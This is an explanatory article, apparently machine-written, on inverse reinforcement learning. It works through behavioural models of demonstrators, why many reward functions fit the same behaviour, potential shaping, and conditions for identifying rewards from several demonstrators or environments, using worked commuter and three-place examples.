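# Inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations: why rewards are hard to identify and why demonstrators do not show what they prefer

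## Inverse reinforcement learning and what it assumes about the demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action according to how desirable it is, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In IRL, the program starts with recorded behaviour, such as a few thousand car journeys, and searches for a reward function that would explain it. The person or agent in the recordings is called the demonstrator.

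IRL exists largely because good reward functions are hard to write by hand. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car that has to merge into congested traffic. A designer might award +1 for each action that reduces the difference in speed between the car and its neighbour, and −1 for each action that increases it. This reward leaves out the distances to the cars in front and behind, and each added term needs its own weight, tuned by trial and error. Recordings of ordinary drivers on the same ramp already contain these trade-offs, if someone can extract them. Economists have worked on nearly the same problem for decades under the name of dynamic discrete choice. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the examples of workers choosing between job offers and physicians choosing treatments, where the researcher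 sees the choices and wants to infer the preferences behind them.

### Environments, rewards and policies

A commuter can take either of two routes to the office each morning. The direct train takes 40 minutes, and the only choice on board is between the front and rear coaches, which makes no difference. The other route involves changing trains and choosing between two platforms at the interchange. It takes 37 minutes if the commuter picks the right platform, but 67 if they pick the wrong one and end up on a slow train.

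The environment consists of the states the commuter can be in (the home station, the direct train, the interchange, the office), the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Suppose the commuter cares only about time and loses one point of reward for every ten minutes. The direct journey then earns −4, the change done properly −3.7, and the change done badly −6.7. An environment and a reward function together form a Markov decision process.

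A policy specifies which action the commuter takes in each state, or the probability of each action. "Always take the direct train" is a policy, and so is "take it on six mornings out of ten". Policies are compared by the total reward the commuter can expect from each over time. Later rewards usually count for less, by an amount set by the discount factor γ, a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away counts for 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of what it would count for now. Over a single train journey γ is so close to 1 that we can ignore it in this example. The value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward the commuter can expect after taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible from then on. At the home station the direct train has a value of −4 and the faster train −3.7. Under an optimal policy the commuter takes only actions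 with the highest value, and so changes trains and never misses the platform.

In 1998, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, posed the inverse problem of determining the reward function that an agent is optimising. The observer has measurements of the agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what the agent senses, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body. The requirement for varied circumstances turned out to be demanding, since most datasets show a demonstrator in only one environment. So did the assumption that the agent is optimising something. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its first full mathematical treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They still assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, and asked which rewards would make it so.

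### Why infer a reward instead of copying the actions

In behavioural cloning, a program learns directly which action the demonstrator takes in each state, without inferring a reward. This looks simpler, but the learned policy can fail when the environment changes. If the railway closes the direct line and runs a replacement bus, a copy of the commuter's policy has no entry for the bus, while a reward that penalises each minute of travel still applies. Arora and Doshi report that Russell made this argument, noting that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable while the reward remains valid.

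Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a 2018 demonstration by Fu and colleagues. A simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", learned to walk by imitation and failed completely when the experimenters disabled two of its legs. A second ant, trained on a reward inferred with a method designed for transfer, developed a new crawling gait. Economists apply the same argument to people. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past behaviour is almost no guide to how Danes would respond to a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the old tax and used them to compute what owners would do under other taxes. However, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say only that a reward can "in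 principle" transfer, because a reward learned in one environment carries over only to environments that are similar enough in the right respects.

A second reason to recover the reward instead of copying the behavior is that a copy reproduces the demonstrator's mistakes. In chess the reward is known (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), and programs trained to maximize it by playing against themselves became far stronger than any human player. Training a program only to predict human moves would not have rewarded it for finding better ones. Similarly, a reinforcement learner trained on the reward recovered from a clumsy demonstration could perform better than the demonstration did.

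### Three models of the demonstrator

To infer a reward from behaviour, the observer must assume how the demonstrator's reward produces the demonstrator's actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption the behavioural model. They note that a complete account of how human preferences lead to behaviour would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Most IRL algorithms use one of three fairly simple models.

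The oldest assumption is that the demonstrator is optimal. From one trip on the direct train, the observer can then infer that its value is at least as high as that of the alternative, but not how much higher. The inference is also sensitive to inconsistent choices. If the commuter takes the direct train on six mornings and the faster one on four, the observer must conclude that an optimal commuter is exactly indifferent between them, since an optimal policy never takes the worse of two actions.

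People do take the worse of two actions, through inattention or for want of information. The Boltzmann-rational model allows for this by making the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

The sum runs over all the actions b available in state s. The positive number β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. As β approaches zero, the choices become random, and as it grows, they approach optimality. Such a demonstrator is noisily rational, choosing better actions more often and making large mistakes less often than small ones. When there are only two actions, the logarithm of the odds of taking the direct train equals β times the difference between the two values. Six trips against four give odds of 1.5, whose logarithm is about 0.41. With β = 1, the observer therefore concludes that the direct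 train is worth 0.41 points more, or about four minutes.

The same formula lets an observer combine evidence from many trips. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used it to compute a probability for every candidate reward. Suppose the observer starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that the direct train is better by ten minutes' worth of reward or that it is worse by the same amount. With β = 1, each direct trip multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by about 2.7, and each trip with a change divides them by the same factor. After six direct trips and four with a change, the odds are about 7 to 1. Under the optimal model, the first direct trip would have eliminated the second hypothesis and the first trip with a change would have eliminated the first, leaving the observer with no explanation.

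In all such calculations, doubling a commuter's rewards and halving β leaves the predicted behavior unchanged, so we cannot tell from choices alone whether someone cares more or chooses more carefully. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) follows the usual practice of fixing the noise level at 1 and measuring rewards in the resulting units.

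The third model, maximum causal entropy, makes randomness part of the demonstrator's objective. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. It is zero for a certain choice and log 2, about 0.69, for an even split between two options. The demonstrator maximises the expected discounted sum of reward plus α times the entropy of the choice at each step, where α is a positive weight. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the entropy bonus as a way to treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes, so that an imperfect demonstration still has some probability under the model. The entropy is called "causal" because it includes only the randomness in the demonstrator's own choices. An entropy bonus for the whole journey would also reward randomness in the environment, which would give the modelled demonstrator a reason to choose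 unreliable trains.

The resulting policy has the same exponential form as before, with β = 1/α, but with a different notion of value:

Q_soft(s, a) = expected [ R + γ α log Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s′, b) / α) ]

Here R is the immediate reward and s′ the state that follows. If nothing comes after the choice, the second term vanishes and the model coincides with the Boltzmann one. If more choices follow, the models differ, because the entropy model favours situations in which a careless choice does little harm. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a choice between a direct train and a slightly faster route with connections that can be missed. With the commuter's numbers, either coach on the direct train will do, and the freedom to choose at random is worth 0.69 points when α = 1. At the interchange a random choice risks a loss of half an hour, and that freedom is worth only 0.05 points. The entropy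 model therefore gives the direct train an advantage of about 0.64 points, equivalent to six and a half minutes, that has nothing to do with travel time.

The table compares the models, with β and α both set to 1. The middle column gives the share of direct trips each model predicts from the commuter's true travel times. The last column gives the reward an observer would infer under each model after seeing six direct trips in ten, if the observer already knows that the wrong platform adds half an hour.

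| Behavioural model | Direct trips, given the true travel times | What six direct trips in ten imply |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0% | The two routes are exactly equal |
| Boltzmann-rational | 43% | The direct train is better by about 4 minutes |
| Maximum causal entropy | 59% | The route with a change is better by about 2½ minutes |

Every row of the last column is based on the same data, but two of the models lead to different conclusions even about which route the commuter likes better.

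An observer cannot always learn what the noise means by collecting more data of the same kind. Kang proves that, with suitable scaling, the entropy model predicts exactly the same behaviour as a model from economics in which the commuter makes no mistakes. In the economic model, the commuter always takes the best option, but the value of each option changes from day to day for private reasons the observer cannot see, such as a heavy bag or a wish to sit with a friend. If the commuter takes the other train on four trips out of ten, those four trips may be lapses or well-considered decisions, and the difference matters to someone who wants to help the commuter.

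### Reproducing behaviour and learning what someone wants

How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. Ramachandran and Amir name two purposes: learning a policy from an expert, and learning the rewards for their own sake, as when eliciting a person's preferences. Skalse and Abate point out that the inferred reward must match the demonstrator's real intentions if the goal is to understand them, but that the match is not fundamentally important if the goal is imitation, so long as the reward helps with that.

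Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can always set the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of how often the demonstrator takes it. Under the entropy model, this reward fits the behaviour perfectly, but it only restates the behaviour and contains no information about why the demonstrator acted that way.

The commuter provides a less contrived example. Suppose the commuter follows the entropy model but the observer applies the Boltzmann model. The observer infers that the direct train is better by four minutes, when the commuter's reward actually favours the route with a change. The inferred reward and the Boltzmann formula together still reproduce the commuter's choices exactly, with six direct trips in ten. But an assistant that used this reward to book the best ticket would book the wrong train every morning. The observer's predictions would also be wrong if the railway ran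 the fast connection from both platforms. The commuter would then take the direct train on only 44% of mornings, while the observer would still predict 60%.

Four difficulties make it hard to infer a reliable reward from demonstrations. First, demonstrations are ambiguous, because many rewards, including a reward of zero everywhere, are consistent with the same behaviour even when the behavioural model is correct. Second, all three standard models assume a near-optimal demonstrator, who acts well apart from noise, so someone who reliably picks the worse option will appear to prefer it. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) still treats demonstrator suboptimality as a central concern. Third, the hope of outperforming the demonstrator is hard to reconcile with methods that Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* helped to establish,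 in which the learner aims to match what the demonstrator achieves on a list of known features. Fourth, even with a perfect model of how people choose, people may not want a machine to act as they do. A commuter who takes the slower train out of habit, or to show a visitor the way, might well prefer an assistant that books the faster one.

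## One optimal policy explained by many rewards

Rewards would be hard to infer even from a demonstrator who never made a mistake. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell began with a learner that has far more information than any real one: an exact model of the environment, the exact discount factor, and the action the demonstrator takes in every state. Infinitely many rewards always fit this information, and they are the solutions to a set of linear inequalities.

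### The condition a reward must meet

Suppose the environment has N states and k actions, and the reward depends only on the state. We can then write the reward as a column R of N numbers. For each action a, an N-by-N table P_a gives, in row s and column s′, the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. Suppose also that the demonstrator takes the same action, a1, in every state. This assumption loses no generality, because we can relabel the actions separately in each state. If a driver turns left at one junction and right at the next, we call both turns a1.

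The first step is to work out what each state is worth to the demonstrator. The value V(s) is the reward in s plus the discounted value of wherever a1 leads next. For all states at once, this gives

V = R + γ P_a1 V, and so V = (I − γP_a1)^(-1) R

Here I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists when γ is below 1, and it equals the sum I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + … . Its entry in row s and column s′ is therefore the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by a demonstrator who starts in s.

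The second step is to imagine that the demonstrator takes some other action a once, in state s, and then goes back to a1 for good. This deviation is worth R(s) plus γ times the average value of the states that a leads to. By a standard result about Markov decision processes, a policy is optimal exactly when no such single deviation is an improvement in any state. Since R(s) depends only on where the demonstrator already is, it appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, as does γ. What remains is P_a1 V ≥ P_a V, row by row. Substituting the formula for V gives the condition, which Fischer (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out in the same form:

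(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a1

The first bracket is the change in next-state probabilities when the demonstrator takes a1 instead of a, and the rest of the expression gives the value of each next state. So a reward fits if, in every state, no alternative action leads to a higher expected value than a1 does. There is one inequality for each state and each alternative action, or N(k − 1) in all.

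If R = 0, the left-hand side is zero and every inequality holds. The same is true of any reward that is equal in all states, because every row of P_a1 and P_a sums to 1 and the difference cancels. When the reward is the same everywhere, no action is better than another, so every policy is optimal, including the observed one. The feasible reward set contains much more than these trivial cases, since doubling any reward that fits, or adding two of them together, gives another. Replacing ≥ with > excludes the zero reward and leaves only the rewards for which a1 is the single best action in every state, but there are usually still infinitely many of them.

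### Three places

A small example shows how much the reward can vary while the same policy stays optimal. There are three places, A, B and C, and the demonstrator can move from any one to any other or stay put. Wherever they start, they go to B and stay there. The discount factor is 0.9.

Here a1 is "go to B", and every row of P_a1 is (0, 1, 0). The demonstrator collects the reward of the starting place once and then the reward of B for ever, which is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 times R(B). The values are therefore

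V(A) = R(A) + 9R(B), V(B) = 10R(B), V(C) = R(C) + 9R(B)

For the alternative "go to A", the condition is V(B) ≥ V(A), which simplifies to R(B) ≥ R(A). For "go to C", it simplifies to R(B) ≥ R(C). The six inequalities only repeat these two conditions for each starting place. Every reward under which B is at least as good as A and C fits the demonstration, so we learn nothing about how A compares with C.

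Two of these rewards, listed in the order A, B, C, are (0, 1, −5) and (0, 1, 0.9). C is terrible under the first and almost as good as B under the second. A learner with either reward goes to B and stays there, so nobody could tell the two learners apart by watching them.

Now suppose that B closes while the learner is at A. If the learner has inferred the reward (0, 1, 0.9), its best remaining plan is to go to C and stay. If the true reward is (0, 1, −5), it loses 5 points at each step there, for a total discounted loss of 5 × 9 = 45 points, whereas staying at A would have lost nothing. By comparison, the demonstrator earned only 9 points by going from A to B and staying there. A learner that makes the opposite mistake, wrongly believing C to be terrible, stays at A and forgoes only 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 points.

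The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's view that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". That may well be true of the demonstrator's actual reward, but the learner has only some reward from the feasible set. In this example, all the rewards in that set lead to the same behavior until B closes, and until then the learner could do just as well by copying the demonstrator. Once B closes, the learner needs the reward because copying no longer works, but the feasible rewards now lead to different behavior.

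### Rules for choosing among the rewards that fit

Ng and Russell called the existence of so many solutions "degeneracy" and suggested two heuristics for picking one. The first is to choose the reward that maximises the difference in value between the demonstrator's action, a1, and the next-best action, summed over all states. Doubling the reward would double this sum, so the learner also needs a cap, R_max, on the size of any single reward.

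The second heuristic is a preference for simple rewards. The learner subtracts a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values of all the rewards, which tends to push the rewards of most states to exactly zero. As λ rises, the selected reward becomes simpler, until at some threshold λ₀ it is zero everywhere. Fischer suggests a λ just below λ₀, which gives the simplest reward that is not zero everywhere. Both heuristics keep the problem linear, so it can be solved efficiently by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities.

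We can solve the problem by hand for the three-place example, with rewards between −1 and 1. In all three states, the margin is the reward of B minus the higher of the other two rewards. The linear programme leaves out a common factor of γ.

| Penalty λ | Selected reward (A, B, C) |
|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | (−1, 1, −1) |
| Between 1.5 and 3 | (0, 1, 0) |
| Above 3 | (0, 0, 0) |

Just below the threshold of 3, the learner infers the reward (0, 1, 0), which is a sensible summary of the demonstration. This reward gives A and C the same value, although nothing the demonstrator did shows how they compare. If B closes, the learner has no reason to prefer A or C. If it chooses between them by coin toss and the true reward is (0, 1, −5), it loses 22.5 points on average.

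If we also raise the cap to 5, we can compare the two earlier candidates under these rules. The reward (0, 1, −5) has a total margin of 3 and a total size of 6, so it scores 3 − 6λ. The reward (0, 1, 0.9) has a total margin of 0.3 and a total size of 1.9, so it scores 0.3 − 1.9λ. The first scores higher if λ is below about 0.66, and the second scores higher if λ is above that. So with the same demonstration, the programmer's choice of λ can determine whether the learner treats C as terrible or nearly ideal.

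Such rules therefore select a reward without supplying evidence for it. An observation is evidence for one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first. If B is strictly the best place, an optimal demonstrator goes there with certainty, whether C is worth −5 or 0.9, so even a thousand more trips to B would not change the odds between the two rewards.

The zero reward is a partial exception. If an indifferent demonstrator picks at random among the three places, the chance of ten trips to B in a row is 1 in 59,049, so a learner that sees them has good reason to reject the zero reward. But this is only evidence that the margin is above zero, not that it is wide rather than narrow. Demonstrators who make mistakes are different, because how often they make a mistake depends on how much reward the mistake loses them.

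The heuristics are still useful in practice. A learner never computes values perfectly, and if B is only 0.1 points better than C, a small error can send it to the wrong place. A wide margin protects against this, which matters if the aim is to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour in the same environment. Preferring simple rewards can also be a reasonable prior if we know that the task has one goal and little else. Ng and Russell presented both rules only as natural heuristics, and according to The Gradient they noted that other useful ones might exist.

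### Grid worlds and the mountain car

Their experiments used small problems with known rewards. In the first, an agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid from the lower left corner to the upper right, where it stops. It can try to move in any of the four compass directions, but 30% of the time it moves in a random direction instead. Only one square carries a reward. The learner had to recover the reward from the optimal policy and the transition probabilities, which give 25 × 3 = 75 inequalities for 25 unknown rewards. With a higher penalty, the recovered reward became simpler. Shaz-5 later repeated the experiment in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments* and obtained a reward close to the true one.

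The algorithm did well, but the test suited it. The true reward was zero in 24 of the 25 squares, and a penalty on the size of rewards tends to select rewards like that. If the true reward had also been slightly negative in some squares that the agent would rarely visit anyway, the same policy might have been optimal, and the algorithm would probably have returned the same simple reward.

The second problem, the mountain car, is a standard test in reinforcement learning. A car in a valley has an engine too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The true reward is −1 for every time step until the car reaches the top. The car's position and speed vary continuously, so the learner cannot store a separate reward for each of the infinitely many states. Ng and Russell instead wrote the reward as a weighted sum of 26 fixed bell-shaped functions,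 so the learner had to find only the weights.

Values are then easy to compute, because the value of a policy under a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of its values under each reward. There are infinitely many inequalities to check, so the learner checks them at a finite sample of states. There may also be no combination of the 26 functions, apart from zero, that makes the demonstrator's policy exactly optimal. The learner is therefore allowed to violate some inequalities, but each violation counts double in the score. Fischer notes that the factor of 2 was a heuristic choice.

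The mountain car also shows that two different rewards can lead to the same driving. Suppose the reward were 0 on the way and +1 on reaching the top, with later rewards discounted. The best policy would again be to get there as fast as possible. Now add a button that ends the trip at once, with no further reward or penalty. A car that loses a point on every step should press the button immediately, while a car that gains a point at the top should ignore it and drive on. We could not predict which the car would do from watching it climb the hill, however many times we watched.

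Ng and Russell's third algorithm handles the more realistic case in which the learner has only recorded journeys, not the complete policy. Recordings contain less information than the full policy, so the ambiguity can only get worse. The learner estimates the demonstrator's value from the recordings and looks for weights that make it higher than the values of policies the learner has generated itself. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the comparison set and repeats. Ng and Russell also tested their methods on a continuous version of the grid.

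### The best policy and the ranking of the rest

Ng and Russell's condition covers rewards that depend only on the state. Skalse and Abate extend the analysis to rewards that can also depend on the action and on where it leads. They assume that the learner knows every optimal action in every state, and they prove that two rewards R₁ and R₂ then look the same exactly when there is some function ψ, assigning a number to each state, such that

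expected [ R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′) ] ≤ ψ(s), with equality exactly when a is optimal in s under R₁

We can use the formula to build rewards that fit the demonstration. We choose any value ψ(s) for each state, set the expected reward of each optimal action so that its total equals ψ(s), and give every other action any reward that keeps its total below ψ(s). The three-place example has nine combinations of a place and an action. Three are the trips to B (including staying there), and their rewards follow from the three values we chose. The totals for the other six can each fall short by a different amount, whether a hundredth of a point or a million points. The demonstration therefore doesn't determine any of the nine rewards.

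Allowing the reward to depend on the action also allows explanations that the simpler condition leaves out. The demonstrator may not care for B, and may go there because the roads to A and C have tolls. A learner that had inferred a liking for B would then wrongly predict what the demonstrator would do if the tolls were removed.

An optimal policy does determine the best behaviour in the environment where the learner observed it, since the learner could simply copy the policy. But this depends on the assumption that the demonstrator reveals all the optimal actions, and Skalse and Abate show that it can fail without that assumption. Suppose the true reward is (0, 1, 0), and the learner thinks that the demonstrator may have been indifferent between A and B and gone to B out of habit. Then (1, 1, 0) fits as well. A learner that adopts this reward may decide to stay at A, where the true reward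 is 0, even though B is available and the demonstrator went there every time.

With the assumption restored, the learner knows which policies are best but usually not how the others compare. Skalse and Abate prove that in every environment, except those with one state and two actions, some rewards have the same optimal policies but rank the remaining policies differently. With one state and two actions, knowing which action is better is enough to rank all policies, because a policy is better the more often it takes that action. With a third action, we may not know which of the two inferior ones is worse. The table gives the total discounted reward from A for four policies in the three-place example.

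| Policy | If the reward is (0, 1, −5) | If the reward is (0, 1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Always go to B | 9 | 9 |
| Always go to A | 0 | 0 |
| Always go to C | −45 | 8.1 |
| Go to B with probability 0.8, otherwise to C | −1.8 | 8.8 |

The last row shows why the ranking matters even if B never closes. Training by trial and error rarely produces an exactly optimal policy. A learner that reaches B four times out of five and otherwise ends up in C has done nearly as well as possible under the second reward. Under the first, it would have done better to stay at A. Anyone deciding whether an imperfect policy is good enough to use needs to know how bad its mistakes are, and an optimal demonstrator's behavior doesn't show this because it contains no mistakes.

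In a few cases, the optimal actions do determine the full ranking of policies. If there is only one state, with three actions, and two of them are optimal, the third must be worse, so a policy ranks higher the less often it takes that action. If all actions are optimal everywhere, all policies are equally good. Skalse and Abate regard such cases as marginal. They do not calculate how far apart two rewards with the same optimal policies can be, because this depends on the environment and is hard to work out, but they expect the distance to be quite large in typical cases.

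Their results on transfer suggest that the problem with the closed door at B arises in other cases too. If the transition probabilities differ in even one state between the old environment and the new one, some rewards that fit the demonstration perfectly have the wrong optimal policies in the new environment. This happens because the reward may depend on where an action leads, while the demonstration constrains only the average reward over the destinations that actually occur. "Go to B" never led to A in the original environment, so a reward that fits the demonstration can assign any number to that outcome. This is a worst-case result, and a learner with good grounds for excluding such strange rewards in advance may do much better, but those grounds would have to come from somewhere other than the optimal policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch also note that perfect information about optimal behaviour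 does not identify the reward. They make progress by studying demonstrators who randomise in a known way and by combining observations from more than one environment or discount factor.

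## A noisily rational demonstrator watched in several environments

Unlike an optimal demonstrator, a noisily rational one sometimes goes to C by mistake, and how often this happens shows how bad C is. Suppose the demonstrator in the three-place example follows the maximum causal entropy model with α = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the reward depends only on the place, the probability of heading for a place is proportional to exp(0.9 × its reward), wherever the demonstrator starts.

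| Reward (A, B, C) | Trips to A | Trips to B | Trips to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, −5) | 29% | 71% | 0.3% |
| (0, 1, 0.9) | 18% | 43% | 39% |

A few dozen trips are enough to tell these two rewards apart. The frequencies also measure how much the reward differs between destinations. Under the first reward, trips to B are 2.46 times as common as trips to A. The natural logarithm of 2.46 is 0.9, and dividing by the discount factor, also 0.9, gives the true difference of 1 point.

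The calculation works because we assumed the reward depends only on the place. If it could also depend on the action, a toll on the road to C would explain the same frequencies.

### The rewards that fit a noisy policy

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found every reward that fits such a demonstrator when the reward can be any function of state and action. They assume that the observer knows the policy π exactly, along with α, γ and the transition probabilities. Under the entropy model, the policy is

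π(a | s) = exp( (Q_soft(s, a) − V(s)) / α )

where V(s) is the value of being in state s, including future entropy bonuses. Taking logarithms and writing Q_soft as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state gives

α log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s)

and therefore

r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

The observer knows everything on the right except V. Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour places no constraint on V at all. We can choose any function v, put it in place of V, and define a reward by the last formula. If v really is the value function for this reward, each action is worth r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)], which equals α log π(a | s) + v(s). The value of the state is then

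α log Σ_a exp( log π(a | s) + v(s)/α ) = v(s) + α log Σ_a π(a | s) = v(s)

because the probabilities sum to 1. So v is consistent with the reward it produced, and Cao and colleagues show that no other value function is. The reward therefore reproduces the observed policy exactly, whatever v we chose.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With N states and k actions, there are Nk rewards. The policy gives N(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so N dimensions of the reward remain free. In the three-place example, the demonstrator's behaviour fixes six of the reward's nine dimensions and leaves three free, whereas an optimal demonstrator's behaviour gave only inequalities that the reward must satisfy.

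### Potential shaping

Replacing one v with another changes the reward by potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Potential shaping assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory, the potential added on entering each state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, which is the same for every policy.

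Let the true reward be (0, 1, −5), and give C a potential of 10 and the other places a potential of zero. With γ = 0.9, this adds 9 points for entering C, subtracts 1 point for each step spent staying there, and subtracts 10 points for leaving. Someone who enters C and stays forever gains 9 points at once and then loses 1 point a step, which totals 9 points after discounting. Someone who leaves on the next step gains 9 points and loses 0.9 × 10 = 9. The extra rewards cancel in both cases, so the demonstrator behaves exactly as before.

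Suppose a learner infers this shaped reward and then uses it with γ = 0.5. From A, the learner can go to B and stay, for a total of 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 point. Or it can go to C, collect 9 points on the way, and then lose 6 points a step (the true 5 and the extra 1). Those losses add up to 6 after discounting, so the total is 9 − 6 = 3, and the learner chooses C. Under the true reward, this plan is worth −5, which is 6 points less than going to B. Even a learner that starts at B leaves for C, because it values that plan at 4 and staying at 2.

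The potential no longer cancels because the learner discounts the later losses more heavily than the demonstrator did. In effect, the learner receives a bonus of (0.9 − 0.5) × 10 = 4 points every time it heads for C.

### Watching a second demonstrator

We can use the same failure to detect the wrong reward by watching someone with the same tastes but a discount factor of 0.5, because the two rewards predict different behaviour for that person.

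| | Trips to C at γ = 0.9 | Trips to C at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.3% | 3% |
| Reward with a potential of 10 at C | 0.3% | 63% |

In general, each demonstrator supplies one version of the formula for r(s, a), with their own policy, value function and environment. As both have the same reward, we can set the two versions equal:

α log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = α log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)]

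There is one such linear equation for each state and action, which gives Nk equations in 2N unknowns, the values of v₁ and v₂. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding the same constant to every reward does not change either demonstrator's behaviour. Cao and colleagues prove that if this is the only freedom left, the behaviour of the two demonstrators together identifies the reward up to a constant.

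In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned this requirement into one that a computer can check. We place the matrices I − γ₁P_a for the first environment beside those for the second, with one block of rows for each action. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the resulting table of coefficients has rank 2N − 1, meaning that 2N − 1 of the equations are independent. For the three places at discount factors 0.9 and 0.5, five of the nine equations are independent, as the condition requires. The second demonstrator therefore rules out the potential at C and every other non-constant potential.

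The condition often holds. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 every time. They also tested a 100-square grid in which a move sometimes goes astray to a neighbouring square. Two demonstrators were enough to recover the reward if their moves went astray with different probabilities, 20% and 40%, or if the probability was the same but they discounted future rewards differently.

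A deadline can also take the place of the second demonstrator. As it approaches, the demonstrator has less future to consider, and at the last step has no reason to think beyond it. If the reward stays the same over time and the observer knows what the final state is worth, the resulting changes in behaviour help separate immediate rewards from future ones. Cao and colleagues give exact conditions for this. Two steps are enough in the three-place example.

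Of these options, changing the environment is probably the easiest to arrange with real people. We can watch a driver in two cities, but we cannot easily make the driver more impatient. We could instead compare two drivers with different discount factors, but the equations assume that both have the same tastes, and they may well not.

### Filling the gap by assumption

Economists often have data from only one environment, and they usually assume a discount factor instead of estimating it. The classic example of dynamic discrete choice is John Rust's 1987 model of when a bus company's maintenance manager replaced engines. Many reward functions can still fit the data in such models, so economists commonly choose among them by setting the reward of one action to zero in every state.

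If an observer of the three places assumes that staying put always earns nothing, only one reward fits the behaviour. It equals 9 times the difference in true reward between the destination and the starting place, so going from A to B earns 9 points, going from A to C loses 45, and staying at C forever earns nothing. This is a strange description of someone who actually loses 5 points for each step at C, but it reproduces their behaviour exactly.

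The observer can even use the inferred reward to predict behaviour under some conditions never observed. If the government adds a toll of 2 points to every trip to B, the observer can subtract 2 from the inferred reward for those trips and predict the new behaviour correctly, because the true and inferred rewards still differ only by a potential. But if the demonstrator's discount factor falls to 0.5, the observer predicts that 99% of trips will be to B, when the true figure is 60%. An arbitrary normalisation can therefore fit the original data perfectly and still give wrong predictions for some changes.

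### Rewards that no number of demonstrators can reveal

A commuter choosing between two trains may hate rain, but the weather doesn't depend on which train they take, so their dislike lowers the value of both equally and never affects the choice. Rolland and colleagues prove that whenever the environment contains an exogenous variable, one that changes independently of what the demonstrator does, the reward can't be identified up to a constant from any number of demonstrators. This holds even if the variable behaves differently in each demonstrator's environment, as weather does in different cities.

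This matters less than it might seem, since an assistant that only books trains doesn't need to know how much the commuter hates rain. It would matter if the assistant could choose which city the commuter lived in. Rolland and colleagues therefore also ask the weaker question of when every reward that fits the first two environments gives the best policy in a third. They find that this happens exactly when watching a demonstrator in the third environment wouldn't narrow down the reward any further.

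In an example from finance, a firm decides how much to invest while its productivity rises and falls for reasons outside its control. The observer watched two such firms, whose productivity shocks had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04. The model has 400 states, so identifying the reward would require a rank of 799, but the rank was only 552. The reward therefore remained ambiguous, but the weaker condition held for a third environment with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the observer could predict a firm's behaviour there.

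Knowing the form of the reward helped even more. When the observer knew that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, observing the two firms was enough to identify the weights exactly. But someone has to choose the right three quantities first, because the demonstrations don't determine them.

### Designing the environments

An experimenter who can choose the environments can learn much more. Amin and Singh (2016) studied this case in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for optimal demonstrators and rewards that depend only on the state. They distinguish two sources of ambiguity. Representational unidentifiability concerns rewards that lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment. For example, no experiment can detect whether all rewards have been multiplied by a positive number or had a constant added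 to them. Amin and Singh also put the zero reward in this category. Experimental unidentifiability concerns rewards that lead to the same behaviour in the environments observed so far but would lead to different behaviour in others, so better experiments can remove it.

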